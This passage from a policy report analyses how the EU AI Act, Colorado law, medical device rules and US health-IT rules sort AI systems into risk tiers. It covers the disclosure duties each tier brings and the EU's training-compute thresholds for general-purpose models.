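A listed system can still leave the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if it meets any one of four conditions:

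- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned documents into text or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by polishing a text that someone has drafted.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A program that looks for anomalies in a teacher's past grading would qualify.
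- It performs a preparatory task for one of the listed assessments, such as indexing files.

The ranking tool meets none of these conditions. Scoring candidates involves judging their merits, so the task is neither narrow nor procedural, and the score is part of the assessment rather than preparation for it.

Finally, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may not involve prediction or judgement. Ranking job candidates clearly is profiling, so the firm's tool would be high-risk even if it seemed to meet one of the conditions.

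The four conditions and the profiling rule apply only to systems listed in Annex III, so a system that enters the tier by the product route cannot use the conditions to leave it.

### Small changes to the CV tool

Suppose the firm removes the ranking and sells a version that only reformats CVs into a database recruiters can search. The European Commission would exempt this version because it has no material effect on who gets the job. The Commission would also exempt software that schedules interviews, or that checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register and reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed".

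The difference between exempt and high-risk tools is smaller than these examples suggest. The same draft classifies as high-risk a sourcing tool that shortlists profiles matching criteria recruiters enter, such as years of experience and technical skills. A recruiter who types those criteria into the firm's exempt database may get much the same list. Presumably the database is exempt because the recruiter does the filtering rather than the software. If the firm later adds a "best match" option to the search box, the database would probably become high-risk.

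A version that only flags problems could be exempt or high-risk, depending on what it flags. If it returns applications that are missing a form, it performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. If it points out contradictions in a recruiter's finished assessment, it improves completed human work and is also exempt, as long as it does not offer a substantially different answer. But if it flags suspicious features of applicants' histories, such as unexplained gaps in employment, it resembles the background-check software that the European Commission treats as profiling and therefore as high-risk.

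The draft's account of completed human work is hard to apply to hiring. Improvements to that work must not change the legal or economic position of the people affected, but an error worth flagging in a hiring assessment could usually change who gets the job. The condition on decision patterns works better here because it lets a human reopen the decision after a proper review. An audit tool that looks for bias in anonymised past decisions is exempt, but one that evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics is profiling them and is therefore high-risk.

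Classification also depends on the customer. If the firm sold its matching software to job seekers to rank vacancies for them, the software would fall outside Annex III because the employer would have no control over it, even though the code could be nearly identical to that of the other versions.

### What a high-risk system's provider and users must disclose

Once the duties apply, the firm and the employers who buy its ranking tool will owe disclosures to several different audiences.

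| Disclosure | Who gives it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Market surveillance authorities, and outside assessors where the law requires one |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Deployers |
| Automatic logs | Provider or deployer, whichever controls them | Authorities, on request |
| Entry in the EU database | Provider | The public, with exceptions such as policing and migration |
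| Serious-incident report | Provider | Market surveillance authorities |
| Notice that a high-risk system is in use | Deployer | People about whom it makes or helps make decisions; for workplace systems, also employees and their representatives |
| Explanation of a decision | Deployer | An affected person who asks for one |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Market surveillance authorities |

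The technical documentation is the most burdensome requirement. It covers the tool's design, training data, testing and risk management, and the firm must keep it for ten years. The Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that compiling it is harder if the provider starts after development has finished. Smaller firms may use a simplified form.

The instructions for the employer cover what the tool is for, how accurate it is, where it is known to fail and how a person should supervise it. The logs record events while the tool runs so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. Whoever controls the logs must normally keep them for at least six months.

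In the rights assessment, deployers consider whom a system might harm and how before they start using it. A private company hiring its own staff generally does not need one. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has published a draft template for the assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers that need an assessment must use it and send the results to the authority.

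Most of these disclosures go to experts and business customers, and the applicant depends on them to act on the information. She can look up the tool in the public database, and she gets a notice that the employer uses it. If she is turned down, she may be able to ask the employer what role the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. She has this right only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer's explanation can hardly be better than the instructions it got from the firm that built the tool.

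An employer can also take on the provider's duties without developing anything. The Data Protection Report warns that if a personnel manager sets up a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs, the company has given it a high-risk purpose and may legally become its provider. The company would then have to produce technical documentation for a system whose workings it cannot see.

The firm's reformatting tool, by contrast, needs little more than a written self-assessment and a registration entry, and there is no middle tier between it and the ranking tool.

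### Later dates and a narrower product route

Under the Act's original text, the duties for listed uses would have begun on 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. The Omnibus, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect six days before the first duties were due to begin.

In its recitals, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. Standards matter to a small firm because a company that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's research service, the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an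 extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

This is a good reason to postpone the duties on testing and documentation, but a weaker one for postponing the notice to applicants or the explanation of a decision, because an employer does not need a technical standard to tell people that it uses a ranking tool. The EU nevertheless delayed all of these duties. The 40-person firm gains sixteen extra months, and the exemption for systems already on the market will also cover what it sells in that time.

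The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also changed the product route by redefining "safety component". The old definition covered components that fulfil a safety function and components whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. Legislators thought it too unclear and feared that providers would classify harmless systems as high-risk. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used solely for convenience, user assistance, performance optimisation or non-safety quality control does not count.

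*Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by Datalawgy, gives examples from the draft guidelines of what is and is not a safety component. Collision detection in a machine is a safety component, as is a system that monitors gas concentrations where an explosion is possible, but software that recommends music in a connected toy is not.

The narrowing is smaller than it looks, because the part about failure still applies. A convenience feature is still a safety component if its malfunction could endanger someone's health or safety, whatever its provider intended. That exception covers health and safety but not property, so a system that only optimises a machine's output, and whose failure could wreck the machine but hurt nobody, no longer seems to be in the tier.

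If a product needs an outside assessment only because of, say, radio interference that does not affect health or safety, its AI no longer counts as high-risk by this route. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does, so that providers can skip the matching requirements. For some products, including cars and aircraft, the Act's disclosure duties apply only through the sector's own rules, even when the AI is high-risk.

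### Guidelines still in draft

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission released a draft on 19 May, in three parts covering general principles, products, and Annex III. The company Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published the final version by early December.

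Like the Article 50 guidelines, the final version will not bind the courts. But national authorities will probably start from the Commission's interpretation, and a firm that departs from it will need to document good reasons for doing so.

Article 6(3) says that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, and then gives four conditions. The most important point in the draft is that the European Commission treats these conditions as exhaustive rather than illustrative, with no separate assessment of risk. A system that meets one of them is therefore not high-risk, even though some risk may remain, and a system that meets none is high-risk however harmless it may be.

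This makes the test easier to apply, because the 40-person firm does not have to estimate how many people its tool might unfairly reject. It also means the provider describes a task where the Act seems to require an assessment of the individual system's risk. The Commission softens this a little by interpreting the conditions in light of whether the system materially influences decisions. The examples depend heavily on material influence, for which nobody has set a numerical threshold.

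The draft also needs to clarify which condition applies to software that organises CVs. It describes organising CVs as a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks. The result for the firm is the same under either condition, but its self-assessment has to name the one it relies on.

### How often the answer is unclear

The best-known measurement comes from *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), by appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in industry. appliedAI collected 106 AI systems used in business functions and tried to classify each one under the draft law. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40%, so the share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been between 18% and 58%. The areas that were difficult to classify included employment, critical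 infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety.

In *Quantitative Study about the Estimated Impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, 2023), computer scientists and lawyers similarly classified AI products and projects from a German database. They estimated that the draft would regulate only about 30% of these, but they too found it was often unclear whether a provision applied. Neither sample was representative, so the percentages are weak evidence about the European market as a whole.

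The European Commission estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. In a survey published in 2022 by appliedAI and several European start-up associations, 33% of 113 AI start-ups expected their systems to be high-risk. The figure may be higher because start-ups cluster in sensitive fields, or because some misread the draft AI Act.

All three studies predate the final Act, and two later changes should have reduced the uncertainty. The legislators added the four conditions of Article 6(3), and the Commission's draft guidelines work through dozens of examples. There seems to be no newer count showing how much these changes helped. A good test would give several lawyers the same set of products, with and without the guidelines, and measure how often they agreed.

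The guidelines are probably most useful to a firm whose product closely resembles one of their examples. Other firms face a long read, since the part on Annex III alone runs to nearly 150 pages. Its hard cases also depend on how much influence a system has, which examples can illustrate but not settle. For instance, a CV tool that highlights relevant experience without giving a score falls somewhere between "presenting factual information", which may be outside the list, and producing a competence profile that shapes the shortlist, which is high-risk.

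### Is a list of uses really based on risk?

Martin Ebers, the legal scholar who objected that providers largely certify themselves, also criticises how the Act sorts AI systems. *Bounding the Black Box* cites him for the view that the Act's risk categories are predefined and inflexible. He favours risk-based regulation but argues that the Act doesn't practise it.

A truly risk-based law would use evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each system. Annex III instead rests on an abstract assessment, so every system with a listed use is high-risk unless an exemption applies. The Act contains criteria for adding uses to the list, but Ebers finds no document explaining how the legislators applied them to the original entries. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Ebers concludes that the list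 is a political compromise and largely arbitrary.

In his view, the high-risk tier includes some systems that pose little risk and misses others that pose more. A program that finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III because of the sector it serves, and its provider must then document why it should be exempt. An AI product used in healthcare may pose real risks to patients but fall outside the tier because it does not legally count as a medical device. Simple deterministic software can carry the same duties as a machine-learning system whose behavior nobody can fully predict. Because so little lies between the high-risk tier and the rest, a slight difference in classification greatly changes a provider's duties.

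Ebers also objects that the Act does not weigh benefits against risks. An opaque system may be more accurate than one whose reasoning people can follow, and a regulator who considers only the risks cannot judge whether the accuracy justifies the opacity. The objection matters less for disclosure than for bans or design rules, since a provider can disclose an opaque system's limits and still sell it.

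Other critics think AI systems can leave the list too easily. *Bounding the Black Box* also cites the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who attributes the broad exemptions in Article 6(3) to industry lobbying. The Commission's narrow reading of the conditions partly addresses her concern but worsens Ebers's, because fewer harmless systems qualify for an exemption.

The usual argument for a list of uses is that it gives firms certainty. A firm can compare its product with a written entry much more easily than it can estimate a probability of harm, especially before it has any customers. A case-by-case test would also leave that estimate to the company that gains from a low one. A tool that ranks job applicants might do little damage at a bakery that hires two people a year and a great deal at a retailer that screens 50,000 applicants, but the firm selling it cannot know in advance who will buy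 it. When a duty applies before the sale, the tool's typical use may be the best information available.

The studies from 2023 weaken this defence without refuting it. The list provided little certainty, since it left experts unsure about 40% of systems, but an open test of "significant risk" would probably have left them unsure about more. The uncertain share should also fall as the Commission and the courts decide cases. A general risk test would also need an agreed level of acceptable risk. *Bounding the Black Box* gives an example from aviation, where the probability of flight control failure may not exceed one in a billion per working hour. No major AI law sets such a number, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for an unfair rejection.

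Defenders can also reply that the EU can correct the list. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Commission must review the list every year and can add, change or remove uses without a new law. It can also amend the four conditions. Ebers himself regards these powers as the way to make the Act more truly risk-based. However, the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. It could add a new kind of hiring software, but covering AI companions that pose risks to lonely users would probably require a new law.

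Ebers may be right about the list's origins, but his argument gives less support to the claim that individual risk assessments would sort systems better for disclosure. Those assessments would depend on error rates, test results and incident reports that providers have to produce only once they are in the tier, so postponing the duties also delays that information. The list is easier to defend as a first guess that regulators revise as the information comes in, which makes the yearly review more important than the original choice of entries.

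### Colorado drops the high-risk label

Colorado tried a similar design in Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024. The bill defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" in fields such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and healthcare. Its exemptions for narrow procedural tasks and the detection of decision patterns were worded much like the EU's. Developers would have had to document their systems for deployers and publish a summary of how they manage the risk of discrimination. Deployers would have had to carry out impact assessments, notify consumers and give reasons for adverse decisions.

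The law never took effect. The legislature moved the start date from February to June 2026 after companies complained about the burden. In May 2026, it replaced the law with a narrower one on automated decision-making technology, which applies from January 2027.

Colorado's new law drops the high-risk label, the impact assessments and the general duty to guard against discrimination. It keeps documentation for deployers, notice to consumers, and an explanation and a chance of human review after an adverse decision. The law still requires sorting systems by use, since our 40-person firm would have to work out whether its tool materially influences hiring. But a mistake in sorting now matters less because the duties on covered tools are much lighter.

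## Sorting medical devices by possible harm

Medical device law is the older model for the AI Act's high-risk tier. US law has divided devices into three classes since 1976. The AI Act took many of its concepts and procedures from European product law, including the intended purpose, the technical file and the outside assessor. But a device's class depends more on how badly a wrong output could hurt someone than on the field the device works in.

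Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that searches brain scans for a blocked artery and alerts the stroke specialist on call when it suspects one. A radiologist still reads every scan as usual. Stroke treatment works best in the first hours, so if staff have come to wait for the alert, a blockage the program misses can leave a patient unable to speak or walk, or kill them.

### Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation

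The EU sorts medical devices into four classes, which rise from I to IIa, IIb and III, and Rule 11 sets the class for software. The rule, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. Such software moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

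Software that monitors bodily processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*, which explains the EU's official guidance on the rule, describes class I as a small category in practice.

Rule 11 classifies software by how severe a harm could be, not how likely it is. If acting on a misread scan could kill, a program that misreads one scan in a million is in the same class as one that misreads one in ten. The manufacturer must still estimate the probability of harm for its risk management file, but the estimate doesn't change the class. Regulators can therefore classify a product without arguing over figures that nobody has until it is in use.

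Read literally, Rule 11 could put almost any diagnostic program in class III, because a doctor who acts on a wrong result can nearly always fatally harm somebody. The EU avoids this in its guidance by interpreting the rule together with an international scheme that also classifies software by what it contributes to the decision.

### The international matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, proposed the scheme in 2014. It combines the state of the patient's condition with the significance of the software's information, and FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* sets out the resulting categories, of which IV is the highest:

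| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A stroke is a critical condition. Software "drives" clinical management when it guides the next step, for example by sorting urgent cases from routine ones, as this alert does. The tool is therefore in category III. If the company sold the same program for diagnosing strokes, it would be in category IV.

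The EU guidance includes an indicative table that translates the matrix into EU classes. Software that diagnoses a critical condition is in class III, and software that drives the management of one is in class IIb, so the stroke alert is probably a IIb device. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes one of the guidance's class III examples, a program that analyses skin images to diagnose melanoma. The EU's version is stricter for the lowest-risk software, because three of the nine combinations are in the lowest international category but none is in class I, the lowest EU class.

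A manufacturer can sometimes word the intended purpose of the same code as either diagnosing a stroke or flagging a suspected one. This gives it some room to choose the device's class.

### The three US classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies devices by which controls are needed for reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. For class I devices, such as simple bandages, general controls on registration, labelling and manufacturing are enough. Class II devices must also meet special controls that the FDA writes for their type, and most need FDA clearance before sale. Class III devices need full approval, which normally requires clinical evidence for the individual product.

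In 2018, the FDA authorised Viz.AI's stroke-alert software, Contact, and created a class II category for software that triages scans. Later products can usually get clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial.

The stroke tool is thus one step below the top in all three schemes. But the schemes agree less than this suggests, because US class II is very broad. In the EU, a company that turned its alert into a diagnostic program would probably move up a class and have to give the public more information. In the United States, many programs that help doctors diagnose cancer are in class II with the stroke alert.

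### What each class must disclose

Manufacturers of devices in every class must give users instructions that cover the device's purpose, risks and limits, although EU law exempts class I and IIa devices that people can use safely without instructions. Manufacturers also keep technical documentation for the authorities. The classes differ more in who checks that documentation and what information the public receives.

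| Class | Who checks before sale | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU class I | For most software, only the manufacturer | No summary |
| EU classes IIa and IIb | A notified body | No summary, unless the device is an implant |
| EU class III | A notified body | Summary of safety and clinical performance |
| US class I | Usually nobody | Usually no summary |
| US class II | Usually the FDA, through clearance | Summary of the device and its evidence |
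| US class III | The FDA, through approval | Longer summary of safety and effectiveness |

A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. GMP Insiders' *MDCG 2019-11 Rev.1* confirms that a notified body must assess all software in class IIa and above, while makers of class I software can declare compliance themselves.

In the EU, a higher class mainly brings more scrutiny, and public disclosure increases only at the top. The notified body reads the stroke tool's technical file and the hospital receives the instructions, but the patient's family can find little beyond what the company chooses to publish. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* points out that most medical AI has no public summary because only class III and implantable devices need one, so neither doctors nor patients can look up whether a product works for older people.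 The EU's device database does not record which software uses AI.

The United States comes closer to a uniform duty. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the FDA makes summaries available for all the devices it clears or approves, but these may lack information that some readers need. If a company also sells its stroke tool in the United States, a hospital in Munich may therefore learn more about the tool from the FDA's website than from the EU's database.

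### How much the public can find out

Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, tested how much companies disclose about AI devices in class IIb, where EU law requires no public summary. They assessed all 14 class IIb radiology products listed on a Dutch register of such software in January 2023, including programs that detect breast cancer, measure lung nodules and sort chest X-rays by urgency. The researchers searched company websites, the EU's device database and open-access papers with a co-author from the company. One of them scored each product on 55 questions, giving one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one.

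The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. For all 14 products, the public documents described, at least in outline, what data the software takes in and what it produces. For seven products, they included nothing about the training data. Only one company discussed what harm a wrong result could do, and it judged that harm negligible. No company explained how it monitors for bias once the product is in use.

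Much of the difference came from scientific publications. Products with a paper scored at least 22.7%, and those without one at most 11.8%. The EU's database helped very little. Registration was not yet compulsory, and only four of the products were in it. Their entries contained no documentation of how the companies had designed or tested the software.

These scores are a fair guide to what an outsider would find, but not to what the companies know or tell others. The companies may have given hospitals and notified bodies much fuller documents. One person did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each company's website, though that is probably longer than most patients would spend. Fehr and colleagues also chose the questions themselves and gave points for an answer without checking whether it was true. They looked at only one class, so their results cannot show whether the public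 summary for class III makes those devices more transparent.

Results from the United States are also poor, despite the wider duty to publish. Published summaries for 1,012 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2024 averaged 3.3 out of 17 on a scale covering how developers built and tested their models. Nearly half mentioned no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. After the FDA issued voluntary principles of good practice for machine learning in 2021, average scores rose by only 0.88 points (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). The American and European scales cover different questions, so their scores cannot show which system is more open.

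Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found similar gaps in the public documents for 691 devices. The documents for 323 devices did not give the study design, and those for 660 omitted the demographic make-up of the people in the data. Only six devices had data from randomised trials. A hospital whose patients are mostly elderly or mostly Black usually cannot tell from these documents whether anyone tested a device on similar patients.

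Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, later looked beyond the FDA's own documents, searching the trial register and the medical literature for every AI device authorised up to December 2025. HealthDay reports that 2.5% of the devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and that only three studies had measured outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes the team's warning that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", because the agency also receives reports that clinicians cannot read. The team still considered that gap in transparency a real problem.

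The American experience suggests that a duty to publish something about every reviewed product achieves little unless the law also specifies what companies must say. Extending the EU's class III summary to class IIb devices would be useful only if the summary had to cover training data and performance in different patient groups. Fehr and colleagues recommend specific legal requirements because the companies hardly used the many voluntary reporting templates available to them.

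### A fixed list of facts for every predictive tool

American health-IT rules contain such a list, but only for a few more weeks. Since January 2025, developers of certified electronic health record software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply with it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that a tool counts as predictive if it supports decisions using relationships that its model derived from training or example data.

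The list covers who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patient population, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed in testing, and how the developer will maintain it. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the list to a nutrition label. The list is the same for an alert about sepsis, which can kill within hours, as for a score that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

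Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to take part in important Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey cited in the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had certified software. The duty therefore covered most of American medicine without anyone having to classify tools by risk. Its main gap was that it applied to the developer of the record software, so it could miss a tool that a hospital bought elsewhere and connected itself.

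In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed dropping both the list of facts and the risk management requirement. It finalised the change on 26 October 2026. The requirements end on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule was far narrower than the proposal. ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it still abolished the list of facts.

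According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the burden on developers discouraged investment, and that responsibility for the safety of algorithms lay with the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. The proposal also had a political reason, since the Trump administration had revoked the Biden-era AI order that the original rule cited and had told agencies to review what they had done under it.

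The point about clinicians is the usual objection to disclosure, and it is probably right about a doctor on a night shift. But a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the list, and some said its real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. Those teams could use it to compare a vendor's promises with the tool's results. They can still ask for the same facts in a purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic advises, but a small rural hospital has much less power to insist on them than a large chain.

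The size of the burden is hard to estimate. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, a figure also reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), but that includes savings from the other criteria. The list was in force for less than two years, so researchers had little time to measure whether it improved care or purchasing.

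The argument that the FDA will ensure safety is the weakest of the three, because many decision-support tools are not legally medical devices. US law exempts software that supports a health professional's decision without analysing medical images, as long as the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on that recommendation. A program that suggests drugs from a patient's written history often qualifies for this exemption, but the stroke tool does not because it reads scans.

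Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer several options. The agency revised that guidance in January 2026 and now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the exemption's other conditions.

The exemption rewards disclosure more directly than either a uniform or a risk-scaled duty does, because a vendor can avoid FDA device regulation by explaining a tool's inputs and logic well enough for a doctor to check them. But the vendor judges for itself whether its explanation is good enough, and if it decides that the tool is exempt, it submits nothing that the FDA could use to review that decision.

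### Medical devices under the AI Act

A medical device's European class also affects which duties apply under the AI Act. The Act's rules for regulated products treat AI as high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment. From August 2028, AI software in class IIa or above will therefore be high-risk, while self-declared class I software generally will not.

For the stroke tool, the Act will add requirements on training data, automatic logs, human oversight and instructions that state the software's accuracy. The company will have to give this information mainly to the hospital, the notified body and the authorities. The patient gains much less than the job applicant did in the recruitment example. The notice that a high-risk system is in use, the right to an explanation and the entry in the public database apply only to the Act's listed uses, which don't include reading brain scans.

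Device makers object that they will have to satisfy two laws with overlapping requirements. The Omnibus offers them limited relief by letting them skip requirements that the Commission finds already matched in product law. Medical Device Network reports that a further Commission proposal, made in December 2025, would take medical devices out of the Act's high-risk scope. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists the Act's annex of product laws among the texts the proposal would amend.

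There is a good case for letting manufacturers use one technical file and one assessor. But device law has no detailed equivalent of the Act's rules on training data, and Fehr and colleagues found no public information about training data for half of the products. The Omnibus approach is safer because the Commission has to compare the two laws requirement by requirement before it removes anything. Either way, the public would see little difference, since the Act's documentation on training data is confidential too.

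The same proposal would rewrite Rule 11. According to RAPS, a Commission official said the aim was to match the class of software more closely to clinical risk and avoid classifying it too high. Lawyers disagree about what the new wording would do. Baker McKenzie (2025) expects lower classes for some software, and notes that the main benefit of moving to class I is avoiding assessment by a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the change modest and predicts that nearly all medical software would remain in class IIa or higher.

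If Baker McKenzie is right, software that moves to class I would no longer have an outside assessor. It would then also leave the AI Act's high-risk tier, even without the separate change to the Act's scope. Parliament and the Council must both approve the proposal and will probably amend it. Covington, another law firm, did not expect any changes to take effect before the end of 2026.

### Where the analogy to other AI fails

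The device system works without much public disclosure because a competent assessor is supposed to have read the confidential file. A notified body examines the stroke tool before any hospital can buy it, although the manufacturer chooses and pays that body, which makes the check less independent than it could be. For most of the AI Act's listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses itself. If legislators copy the confidentiality of device law without its assessors, perhaps nobody outside the company will read the file until something goes wrong. The case for publishing more of the file is therefore stronger for those uses.

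Device regulators can also ask for better evidence than regulators of hiring software can. A later scan or an operation will often show whether a patient had a blocked artery, so a company can measure how many strokes its software misses. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done the job, and people disagree about what a fair ranking of applicants would look like. But device tests aren't always published, and there are only three studies of patient outcomes for the 1,357 devices.

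The analogy is weakest for systems without a stable purpose. The stroke tool does one thing, for one kind of patient, in a setting the manufacturer can describe, so people can work out the worst harm it could do. Even for such products, regulators now want more detail than the matrix provides. IMDRF's follow-up document (2025) describes software by a longer set of features and links them to particular hazards and risks. The approach can carry over to a tool that only ranks job applicants.

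Sorting by possible harm is much less useful for general-purpose models than for medical devices, because the same person may use a model to draft a wedding speech and to ask about a numb arm. Somebody will eventually rely on every such model for a decision that could kill, so sorting by the worst possible harm would put them all in the top class, whatever their size or capability.

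## Sorting AI models by training compute and company size

Laws on general-purpose models need a test that does not depend on what people will use a model for. The EU, California and New York start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train the model. Developers have to reserve chips for a large training run, so they can estimate this number long before anyone can test the finished model. Training compute also roughly tracks capability, because models with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and more training data take more compute to train and have usually been able to do more.

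### How to estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model learns from. The factor of six is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token and about four more when the training program corrects the prediction.

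Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which is above it. Users would probably not notice the difference, but only the second version would put its provider in the tier with heavier obligations.

The formula fits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many companies now build sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For sparse models, P should include only the parameters used per token.

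A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Outsiders who know roughly how many chips a company has can make a cruder estimate the same way.

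The Commission accepts an estimate from either method if the provider honestly believes it is accurate to within 30%. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24, the true figure could therefore be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, so the rules cannot reliably distinguish a model trained on 15 trillion tokens from one trained on 17 trillion.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. Under the Commission's general rule, providers count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run. If a provider generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discards, and research that only taught its staff how to train models more efficiently.

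### The EU's two lines

The lower EU threshold helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The Act defines such models by their generality, which is hard to measure, so the Commission's guide is that a model probably qualifies if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the draft figure was 10^22. The Commission raised it because the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and research non-profits.

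The figure is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 can be general-purpose.

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request, and to give information about the model to firms that build products on it. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

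These duties are uniform within the tier, so a provider must produce the same kinds of documents for a model with one billion parameters as for one with 50 billion, as long as neither is in the systemic-risk tier.

Article 51 puts a model in that higher tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once the model crosses that threshold or the provider learns that it will. Because providers plan large runs in advance, the two weeks can start before training begins.

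The provider can try to rebut the presumption with benchmark results or forecasts showing that its model is not among the most advanced. It must comply with the higher duties until the Commission accepts the argument. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough to leave the tier, because the tier exists to make providers assess and maintain such safeguards.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the model's size, capabilities and reach. One sign of reach is having 10,000 business users, which would have put a model in the tier automatically under the November 2023 draft. Six months after designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider.

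Under Article 55, providers in the higher tier must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They disclose most of this to the AI Office rather than the public. Companies that signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, send the Office a safety framework and a report on each model. Their promise to publish summaries applies only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

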